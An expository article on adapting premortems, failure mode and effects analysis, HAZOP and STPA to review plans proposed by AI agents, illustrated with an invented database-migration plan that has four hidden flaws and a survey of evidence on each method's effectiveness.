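# Premortems, failure mode analysis and system-theoretic hazard analysis of plans proposed by AI

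## What the review of a plan looks for, and where the techniques came from

Engineers and managers have several structured methods for finding ways a plan might go wrong before it goes ahead. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part or step can fail and what follows. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses prompts such as NO, MORE or EARLY to identify possible departures from what the designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. People devised all four for human projects and machines. Language models now write plans too, and AI agents carry them out using tools such as email and databases. This raises the question of whether the older methods can catch the faults in an AI's plan, and whether an AI can apply them itself.

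### The point of decision

A planner proposes a sequence of actions, an analyst reviews it for possible failures, someone with authority approves it or sends it back, and an executor carries it out. Each of these may be a person or an AI, and one system may fill several roles. An agent that writes a script, glances over it and runs it has filled all four, and nobody else has seen the plan. Problems are easy to fix before execution, when the plan is still only text. Adding a missing precaution then takes a line of editing, whereas running the plan without it may destroy data that no one can restore.

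Some researchers want to build the separation of roles into AI systems. Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes "open agencies", in which generative models produce a range of plans, independent critics help to choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules. Equally capable models could fill all of these roles. The researcher davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but now considers that draft largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

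### A plan with four hidden flaws

An invented example helps to show what an analyst is up against. A company wants to move its customer records to a new database, and an AI agent proposes six steps:

1. Back up the old database.
2. Pause writes, so that no record changes during the move.
3. Copy the records to the new database.
4. Check the copy.
5. Switch the website over to the new database.
6. Delete the old database.

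The plan reads well. It even includes a backup and a check. But it has four flaws that its wording does not reveal:

- (a) A nightly billing job still writes to the old database. Whatever it records there after step 3 never reaches the new one.
- (b) The check in step 4 compares only row counts. If the copying cuts every address off after twenty characters, both databases still have the same number of rows and the check passes.
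- (c) The backup sits in the storage account that step 6 deletes.
- (d) The old database holds the only record of customers' consent, and nobody told the planner.

An analyst would need different knowledge to find each of these flaws. Anyone who reads the checking script can see that it only counts rows. To notice the billing job or the location of the backup, the analyst has to know how the company's systems are set up, or be able to look. Reading the plan won't reveal the problem with the consent records, because only someone in another department knows the relevant fact. None of these flaws stops the work. Every step can report success, and the damage appears later, perhaps when a customer disputes a bill. Safety specialists call this kind of error a latent failure.

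### Losses, hazards, failure modes, causes and safeguards

The techniques share a vocabulary but don't always define the terms the same way. In the STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a loss involves something that the people affected value. The handbook's examples include death, injury, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. In the database plan, one loss would be billing records that the company can never recover. Another would be contacting customers who had refused, because the company no longer knows who agreed to what.

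A hazard comes one stage before a loss. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case surrounding conditions. Their example is a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, which partly determines whether anyone dies, so they concentrate on the release. The database plan creates a hazard at step 6, when the company no longer has any copy of its customer records outside the new database. This would usually do no harm, but when someone discovers the shortened addresses, the company will have no originals to restore.

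The word "failure" applies on a smaller scale, to a single part or step. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines the failure mode as the way a failure appears to an observer, and the failure cause as the underlying defect or process that produces it. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to the same procedures, illustrates the difference with a transistor whose failure mode is an open circuit and whose failure cause is a cracked chip inside. In step 4 of the database plan, the failure mode is "passes a bad copy", and the cause is that the script compares only row counts.

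A safeguard is anything that prevents a failure or limits its effects. The Department of Defense has a narrower term, "compensating provision", for actions an operator can take to cancel or soften the effect of a failure. The backup in step 1 is a safeguard, but the plan destroys it in the same step that makes it necessary.

These terms are easy to confuse, and confusing them does practical harm. Leveson and Thomas warn that beginners often write down "brake failure" as a hazard when it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and that naming a part so early makes other causes easy to overlook. If an analyst of the database plan writes "the backup fails", attention goes to whether the backup software ran properly, which it did. An analyst who instead writes "the company has no recoverable copy" has a reason to ask what else could cause that, and deletion is an obvious answer.

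Losses can also happen when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device had worked as designed. Similarly, step 6 of the database plan loses the consent records by deleting the old database as instructed.

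### Searching forward and searching backward

An analyst can search forward from a fault to its effects, or backward from a loss to its possible causes. FMEA is the standard example of forward search. In the hardware version that the Reliability Analysis Center describes, the analyst begins with the lowest-level parts and traces each failure upward, first to its local effect, then to the next level, then to the whole system. Applying this to step 4, the analyst would find that if the check passes a bad copy, the website starts to use it and step 6 deletes the good originals.

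Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, with the analyst putting the system failure at the top of a diagram and tracing down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Bell Laboratories originated the method in 1962 for work on rocket launching, according to *Improved FTA Methodology and Application to Subsea Pipeline Reliability Design*. For the database plan, the top entry might be "the company cannot show who consented". The analyst would then ask where the record of consent is kept, and find that it is in the database that step 6 deletes.

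A premortem also runs backward, since it begins with a failure and asks for reasons. STPA broadly does the same, beginning with losses and working down to the commands that could cause them. HAZOP starts in the middle, with a deviation such as "copied too early", and looks for both its causes and its consequences. Many engineers call forward search "inductive" and backward search "deductive", but usage is inconsistent, so "forward" and "backward" are harder to misread. For example, Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, call FMEA's extended form deductive because it begins from a list of failure modes.

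Forward and backward search miss different hazards. Forward search starts from a fault, so it misses harm caused by a step that works as written. An analyst might ask what happens if step 6 fails to delete the database, when the harm would come from deleting it. Backward search starts from a list of losses, so it won't cover the loss of consent records if nobody thinks to list them.

### Finding a hazard and rating it

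Finding a hazard is a different task from judging how much it matters, although many worksheets put the two side by side. Rating usually combines how often something happens with how bad it is. Gutfraind and Bier give the standard formula for total yearly risk:

*R* = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the expected number of times per year that adverse event *i* happens, *cᵢ* is the damage each time, and the sum runs over every event on a list *W*. An event missing from the list adds nothing to *R*, so an analyst who misses the worst flaw in a plan gets a lower, more reassuring number. Gutfraind and Bier argue that systems built on language models are too new and too complex for anyone to list every adverse event and its probability. For now, they recommend qualitative methods, including HAZOP and the extended form of FMEA.

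In the Department of Defense's older procedure, FMEA finds failure modes and classifies the severity of their effects, and a separate "criticality analysis" ranks them by severity and probability together. The Reliability Analysis Center advised against starting the ranking before the FMEA was complete, and cautioned that the resulting numbers were subjective and useful only for relative comparison.

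Failures are even harder to rate in plans. A failure rate makes sense for a valve that opens thousands of times, but the company will move its database only once. If the backup is in the account that step 6 deletes, the plan will delete the backup unless someone notices first. Leveson and Thomas make a related objection to assigning probabilities to software and people, because neither fails at random in the way the calculation assumes. Missing a flaw also does more harm than rating it badly, because an approver can dispute a rating but won't see a flaw that isn't on the list.

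### Where the four techniques came from

Sources disagree about who invented FMEA. The usual account credits the US military in the 1940s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, counts from 1949 but notes that authors differ over the year and the organisation. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA, while *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* says Grumman Aircraft applied it first, to flight control systems. A document from DSI International (2017) places the first formal methods in the aerospace industry of the early 1960s. The accounts may differ partly because some count from informal practice and others from a published procedure. They agree that the early users were examining equipment, and the Department of Defense stated in 1980 that its procedures did not apply to software. FMEA has since spread from parts to sequences of work. Of the 62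 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), 48 used a form of FMEA that starts from a map of the steps in a process, which is close to what the review of a plan requires.

HAZOP was developed at the British chemical company ICI when the industry was quickly building larger plants, some of which failed or struggled. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that the company abandoned within six months of startup. Crawley dates the method's origins to 1964, when ICI staff examined the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to do this. The plant was large and ran continuously, and the method suited that kind of plant best. Analysts later applied it to written procedures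 as well. Crawley reports that one such study, made for a 2015 guide after a fatal accident at a batch plant, found that the original procedure was itself dangerous.

STPA is the youngest of the four. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind it in the 2000s and set it out in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Her model of accidents treats safety as a matter of keeping a system's behaviour within limits, whereas older models explained accidents as chains of failures. She intended it for systems that rely heavily on software, such as aircraft and spacecraft, along with the people and organisations that run them. An analyst can begin STPA before a detailed design exists, so it depends less on a parts list than FMEA does.

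Of these techniques, only the premortem began as a way to review plans. HAZOP is a partial exception, since Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* traces it to "critical examination", a technique that ICI used on management decisions before a production manager, Ken Gee, applied it to the phenol plant. But HAZOP itself developed as a method for plant design. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) introduced the premortem to business readers as a meeting that a project team holds after hearing the plan. The practice is older than the article, as McDermott (2023) remembers a project kickoff some twenty years earlier at which Klein, who then owned the company where McDermott was a new graduate, described a future in which the project had failed and asked everyone for reasons. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout from Klein's 2003 book, puts a "Step 0" before the exercise,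 which requires the team to know the plan. A team that wrote its own plan usually knows it already, but people who receive a plan from an AI have to learn it first.

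## Premortems: explaining a failure that is assumed to have happened

The premortem is the simplest of the four techniques. It needs only a plan, people who know something about it, and a leader who asks them to assume the plan has failed. It doesn't require diagrams or worksheets.

### How the meeting runs

After the team hears the plan, the leader in Klein's version tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, each person silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. The leader then asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has given yet, and continues until every reason has been read out. After the meeting, the project manager reviews the combined list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

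The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gives fuller instructions in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). The briefing covers the first period of operation as well as the project itself, so that people also consider problems that start after the project officially ends. The silent writing can last twenty minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing. People read out one risk at a time, because a first speaker who read a whole list might leave the others with nothing to add. Klein leaves the remedies to the project manager, but EFCOG has the whole group propose one for each risk. Each person can then mark the three risks that worry them most.

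Other versions change the prompt. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet from an American research organisation, sets the failure two years ahead and has the team describe it in vivid detail before discussing causes. It then asks what the team did, what it failed to do, what other people did and which assumptions were wrong.

### What each part is for

In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed and asks them to explain why. The team can't reasonably answer "nothing much," as they could if someone asked what might go wrong in an ordinary review. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it.

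Someone can look for what is wrong with a plan without assuming that it has failed, for example by listing its drawbacks. Experimenters can therefore compare a premortem with a list of drawbacks to see what assuming the failure adds.

The silent writing addresses a problem with conventional brainstorming, where, according to EFCOG, the most vocal people tend to dominate and others follow them. Some health researchers have made the writing central to the exercise. Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues (2017), in *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, used a "brainwriting premortem" with staff at five US veterans' hospitals and clinics because they reasoned that people feel safer contributing on paper than aloud.

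A premortem also gives people permission to dissent, which Klein treats as a main purpose of the exercise. Someone who finds a fault in the boss's plan normally looks disloyal, but in a premortem everyone has been told to find one, so anyone with nothing to say looks unprepared. At the kickoff meeting McDermott remembers, she felt pressure to offer something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. This part of the mechanism may not carry over to a language model, which has no career to protect.

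A premortem's permission to speak openly has limits in organisations where candour is risky. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in an Atlantic Council piece on national security planning, warn that word of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. They also warn that participants may use the exercise to water down the plan, or delay it while they try to remove every risk. Their solution was to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. That may well get people to speak openly, but it leaves nothing for a later approver to check, whereas EFCOG's procedure records every risk on the wall and then in a register.

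### A premortem on the database plan

Suppose the company holds a premortem before it lets the AI agent begin. The leader explains the six steps, then says that six months have passed, the old database is gone and the move has been a disaster. The date matters because none of the four hidden flaws would show on the night of the move. If the leader set the failure on that night, people would think of crashed scripts and a website that won't load.

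Flaw (b), the weak check, is probably the easiest to reach with a premortem, because most people who have moved data before will think of "the copy was wrong and nobody noticed". But this stays a general worry until someone reads the checking script.

The misplaced backup, flaw (c), is harder to find than it looks. Somebody may well write "we needed the backup and couldn't use it", and the natural remedy is to test the backup by restoring from it. The test would succeed, because the backup works until step 6 deletes it, and the team could end up more confident than before. To find the flaw, someone has to know which storage account holds the backup, or think to ask.

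Someone from billing is the best participant for finding flaw (a), the nightly billing job. An experienced engineer might also write "something was still using the old database" without knowing what, and the team could then look through the connection logs. Finding flaw (d), the consent records, depends even more on who is invited. A privacy officer might start from the loss and write "a customer complained and we couldn't prove consent", but a group of database engineers probably wouldn't. MITRE's prompts include the question of who is sad that the project failed, which might at least turn the engineers' attention to the customers. EFCOG suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

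In both of the cases in Klein's article, the premortem brought out something a participant already knew. In one, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other, an executive realised that the project had no time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review, a problem nobody had raised in ninety minutes of discussion. A premortem is good at drawing out such knowledge, but it can't supply facts that nobody present has.

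### Thirty per cent more reasons

Many accounts of the premortem rely on one number from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. According to Collins in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

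Klein's 2007 article makes a stronger claim, crediting the three researchers with finding that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". As Collins points out, the experiment provides no basis for the word "correctly". Later writers have changed the claim again. EFCOG, which attaches Klein's article to its own paper, cites an improvement of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. The original finding was a longer list of explanations, but in July 2026 Salgin, Calzo and colleagues described it as better prediction, writing in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* that imagining an event had already occurred "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%".

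The difference matters when deciding whether to trust the result. A team that would have thought of ten reasons might now think of thirteen, but the 1989 experiment doesn't show whether the extra three would include the billing job or only restate that the project ran late.

### Confidence in the plan

The best-supported effect of a premortem is that people trust the plan less afterwards. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and divided them among five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The comparison with listing only cons is more informative, because people doing that also concentrate on what is wrong with the plan. The extra drop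 suggests that assuming the plan has failed itself lowers confidence.

The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. Some of that rise may reflect how far confidence had fallen. But a manager who feels reassured at the end of a premortem is relying on the solutions, and the experiment did not establish that they were good.

In a smaller experiment, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, showed 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach, which gave people five days to change their email passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than students who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task (*p* = .024). In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the premortem alone and people who did it in groups.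 With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

Veinott worked on both of these projects and Klein on the first, so a result from other researchers is useful. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 participants: 937 predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Some participants imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. The premortem again reduced confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining a good result.

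A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. An approver would want people to lose more confidence in bad plans than in good ones, and none of these results shows that they do. A premortem may also lower confidence in a plan regardless of its quality. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) traces the premortem to hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Someone who spends ten minutes treating a failure as a fact may find it more probable afterwards without having learned anything about the plan.

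The length of the list may matter too. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after they learned their grades. The students' judgements depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on what the thoughts were. If a facilitator insists on twelve reasons, people who struggle to find the last few might therefore take the difficulty as a sign that the plan is sound.

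### Whether the reasons are any good

An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, published in 2016, has come closest to testing the quality of the reasons. Collins describes the design. The researchers recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, put them in teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes with the same plan, taken from a real historical case, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior faculty members scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. They counted a risk as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both.

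The premortem teams identified significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the "black swans", the serious problems that the people in the historical case had missed. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the judges had a record of what went wrong. But the study used only one scenario, and 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams. In the abstract of the related dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop (2018) reports more modestly that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

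Brainstorming may also be a weak baseline. Two experiments compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case, and the results were mixed. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ statistically significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, although the kinds of reason differed. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, those doing the premortem gave more reasons. An AI's plan is usually complex and unfamiliar to the person reviewing it, so the second result is mildly encouraging, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

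EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. Each took about three hours and produced 11 to 60 risks, for a total of 1,232. On the projects that went on to compile a full risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the premortem. Teams found the rest in later reviews, when they went through the project one activity at a time.

EFCOG reads the 74% as a success, but the premortem came first, and whichever method comes first will find the obvious risks. No group of projects used the opposite order for comparison. The remaining quarter may be more informative. The later reviews found about the same proportion of serious risks as the premortems had, so the premortems missed serious risks as well as minor ones. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found these risks because the teams knew more about their projects by then and used lists of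 topics to guide the search.

The lists do seem to include problems that a purely technical review would miss. Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023), in *Foresight for ethical AI*, argue that premortems are particularly useful for problems in how people interact with technology, such as users who lack the skills a system assumes or who don't follow its protocols. In a test case on predictive policing software, they list four factors behind the harm it did. Premortems on other systems had already identified risks resembling three of the four. But the researchers matched these risks to the factors after the harm was known, when warnings are easier to recognise. They acknowledge that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list and that research on premortems is fairly sparse.

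### Whether plans turn out better

Practitioners are enthusiastic about premortems. Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon between 2002 and 2007, and Miller and Rosenblum report that the team learned something new from the premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews. But a careful reading of each plan by a fresh group of experts might also have revealed something new.

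Recent work in health care has the same gap. Salgin and colleagues helped a community health provider in San Diego design a procedure for getting patients to stop smoking. One panel of staff and patients wrote the procedure and a separate panel of clinical staff did the premortem, so the people looking for failures were not defending their own work. They found 28 ways it could fail and proposed 19 solutions, 16 of which went into the final version. The first panel rated that version highly for acceptability and feasibility, but it was rating a procedure it had written. No group worked without a premortem for comparison, and the researchers say its effectiveness is still untested.

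*Premortem light* (2016), a presentation from Michigan Tech, describes the one direct test of performance, in which 48 officer cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem on half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan on the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one approach and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. Because each team served as its own comparison, differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. However, the challenges were short and the cadets could see when a plan was failing, whereas the database plan would appear to succeed for months.

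Gandhi and colleagues found no such benefit. After the exercise, their participants could act to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction, but those who had done a premortem took no more action than the others. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Some of that is realistic, since a basketball fan has no influence over the playoffs. In a review of a plan it would be a problem, because a team that blames the failed database move on an outage at its cloud provider has a believable explanation and no reason to open the checking script.

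These participants mostly worked alone on private predictions and goals, with no silent colleague to encourage to speak and no project manager to collect the reasons and change the plan. The cadets had a shared plan and had to carry it out themselves immediately afterwards. That may be why only the cadets did better, but no experiment has yet varied these conditions separately.

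## Failure mode and effects analysis: taking a plan step by step

A premortem collects whatever comes to people's minds, so a step that worries nobody may get no attention. In FMEA, a team asks the same questions about every step. The Savannah River teams did something similar in their later reviews and found serious risks that their premortems had missed.

### Filling in the worksheet

The team records its answers in a table, with one row for each failure mode. Each row lists the step, what it should achieve (its function) and a way it could fail to do so (the failure mode). The next columns give the immediate result there would be (the local effect) and the eventual result for the people who depend on the work (the final effect). The remaining columns give the cause, any existing check that would prevent or reveal the failure, and the action the team recommends.

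VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a German trade association's outline of the car industry's current procedure, puts the analysis of functions before the analysis of failures. The order matters because an analyst who describes the function of step 4 in the database plan as "run the checking script" will look for ways the script could crash, while one who describes it as "show that every record arrived intact" is more likely to ask whether counting rows could show that.

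A design FMEA examines a product and starts from a diagram of its parts. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example about the electric motor that raises a car window. The part that holds the motor's brushes bends (the cause), the motor intermittently connects the wrong coils (the failure mode), and it turns too slowly and weakly (the effect). An engineer analysing the brush holder would enter the bending as the failure mode and look for its cause.

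A process FMEA examines a sequence of work and starts from a flow diagram. It suits a plan better than a design FMEA does, because a plan is already a list of steps. A design FMEA of the new database might reveal that its disks could fill up, but it wouldn't examine the move. Hospitals often use the process version when they change how they work. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cases, including a children's intensive care unit that was about to replace its electronic patient records. Three people met twice, for three hours in total, and found seven failure modes.

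Three rows for the database plan might look like this:

| Step | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | Final effect | Cause | Existing check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | Keep a copy to restore from | No backup when someone needs it | Nobody can restore the records | Any error in the new database is permanent | Backup is in the account that step 6 deletes | Backup software reports success | Move the backup to another account |
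| 2. Pause writes | Stop records changing during the move | A program goes on writing | Old database changes after the copy | Billing records disappear | Pause doesn't cover the nightly billing job | None | List every program that connects, and redirect each one |
| 4. Check the copy | Show that every record arrived intact | Passes a bad copy | Website uses the bad records | Customers' addresses are wrong and the originals are gone | Script compares only row counts | None | Compare the contents of the records |

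As in a premortem, the analyst can fill in the rows for steps 2 and 4 only by knowing about the billing job and reading the script. The cause in the row for step 1 is hard to identify because it lies five steps later in the plan. An analyst who considers step 1 alone will think of a corrupt file or a full disk instead.

The table has no row for the loss of the consent records, because it lists ways each step can fail, and step 6 loses the records when it works as written. A design FMEA of the old database might catch the loss, because recording consent is one of the database's functions, but someone doing the analysis would have to know that.

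### One failure at a time

In a conventional FMEA, the analyst assumes in each row that everything else works. The row for step 4 above breaks this rule, since a check can pass a bad copy only if the copying has already gone wrong. If the analyst followed the rule, three rows would look harmless. Shortened addresses would do no damage because the check would catch them, a weak check would do no damage because the copy would be good, and nobody would need the missing backup. Yet if all three failures happen together, the company loses the addresses for good.

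Younus and colleagues write that FMEA often fails to capture unexpected interactions between components. Adding rows for combinations of failure modes soon becomes impractical, because 24 of them have 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible groups of three.

Defenders of FMEA can reply that fault trees cover combinations of failures, and *An Improved Failure Mode Effects Analysis for Hospitals*, a review of the procedure recommended to American hospitals, turns to fault trees in its conclusions. For the database plan, an analyst could put "no correct copy of the addresses exists" at the top of the tree. That happens only if the new database has bad addresses, the old database is gone and the backup is gone. The last two conditions both trace down to step 6, so one command can remove two protections that looked independent. Like any backward search, however, the tree covers only a loss that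 somebody has thought of.

### Multiplying three ratings

A long worksheet needs some order of priority. The traditional method is to rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*), where a 10 for detection means that the failure is very hard to notice. The team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first.

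Suppose step 6 might delete the new database along with the old one. This would be a disaster (10), but it is unlikely (2) and people would notice quickly (2), so the RPN is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Suppose also that the website might run slowly for a few days after the switch, and the team rates this 4 on every scale. Its RPN is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the slow website ranks above the deleted databases.

Real worksheets contain similar cases. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, the highest-ranked failure was giving breathing coaching to patients who didn't need it, with a severity of 5 and an RPN of 400. It ranked above staff overriding a failed dose check, which had a severity of 9 and an RPN of 360.

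The underlying problem is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the categories but not the distances between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares them with a doctor's five-point scale of improvement, on which a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. Multiplying the ratings treats them as if they measured those distances. If the team relabelled its top severity category 20 instead of 10, the order of the categories and the failures themselves would stay the same, but the deleted database would now score 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 and overtake the slow website.

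Shebl and colleagues also set out several defects that Bowles, an earlier critic of the RPN, had identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest possible score after 1,000 is 900. Many different failures share a score; for example, 24 combinations of ratings produce an RPN of 60. Small disagreements can have very unequal effects. Failures rated 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both score 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second. Averaging several people's ratings doesn't help, because averages of ordinal ratings have no proper justification either, as the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges about its own method.

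Detection ratings are another problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that a better detection rating can cut the RPN sharply while the hazard stays the same. In a plan, the value of detection also depends on when it happens. A weekly report that reveals shortened addresses might earn a good rating, but if it arrives after step 6, the company will learn about the problem too late to fix it.

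### Action Priority

The car industry knew about these problems for years. AIAG, the American industry group that publishes one of the main FMEA manuals, already suggested in 2008 that companies not use the RPN as their primary measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). The older approach also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest (2020). In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority.

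The team still gives the same three ratings, but it looks up their combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and ranks each failure High, Medium or Low. The team must act on a High failure, should act on a Medium one, and needs only to monitor a Low one. This avoids the false arithmetic and stops a severe failure from tying with a trivial one just because their products match.

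*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same 63 failure modes, using ratings from nine physicists at different Canadian cancer centres. The main comparison used the highest severity rating, the lowest occurrence rating and the average detection rating for each failure mode. The traditional method selected the 30 failure modes that had an RPN in the top quarter or a severity of at least 8. Action Priority selected seven, all of which were among those 30.

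The researchers regard the shorter list as an advantage because it is quicker to work through. But 11 of the 23 failures that Action Priority left out had a severity rating of 9, including a collision between the machine and a patient. A catastrophic failure that is unlikely and easy to notice, like the deleted database, can therefore still be rated Low.

The table doesn't make the ratings more reliable either. The physicists still disagreed after discussion, most of all about detection. Rangel and colleagues found Action Priority less sensitive to such differences, yet it selected 8 failures with average ratings and 38 with worst-case ratings. The traditional method selected 24 and 30, but its total was bound to vary less because a quarter of the list always qualifies.

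For a short plan, a team may not need a ranking. The teams that Färlin‐Helin and colleagues studied found 59 failure modes across their eight processes and planned 52 corrective actions, nearly one for each failure mode. Larger worksheets take more time than many organisations can spare, which is one reason engineers have tried using software, and now language models, to fill them in.

### Whether two teams find the same failures

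Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analyse how two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, were prescribed, given and monitored. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes each. Both had the same facilitator, ground rules, and start and end points.

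The teams described the process in much the same way and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this as an overlap of 17%, dividing the shared failures by the combined total of 100. Each team found about a third of the failures on the other's list.

The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough idea of what both missed, using the same calculation ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches. The estimated total is about 147 possible failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17), of which the teams together found 83. The calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, but some are surely more obvious than others, so the true total is probably higher.

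The teams disagreed even more about priorities. Their top-five lists had no failures in common. One team's RPNs ran from 12 to 168 and the other's from 32 to 576, so if the hospital had acted on every score of 168 or more, it would have addressed three failures using the first team's scores and 34 using the second's. Team membership seems to explain part of the difference. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

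People can disagree about risks even when they rate the same list of failures. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), staff at two American cancer centres drew up a joint list of 87 failure modes for the same radiotherapy machine and then rated them separately. Only six failure modes appeared in both centres' top 20. Some of this difference was legitimate, because the centres used different procedures. But at one centre, the physicists gave "programming the incorrect treatment time" an average RPN of 420, while the therapists who operate the machine gave it 12.5. The two groups roughly agreed on how serious the mistake would be, but not on how often it would happen or whether anyone would notice. When the physicists at that centre repeated the exercise two years later, 16 of their original top 20 were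 still there, so their ratings were fairly consistent over time.

Agreement may be better when the categories are broad. An abstract in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014) describes a team that sorted 81 steps into high, intermediate and low risk by RPN, then changed only ten of them after discussion. However, the members were reviewing an existing grouping, which is an easier test than producing the same one independently. Most of these studies come from health care, but *The reduction of irregularities in the use of “process FMEA”* (2010) also found inconsistent practice at seven car-parts suppliers that were required to use FMEA.

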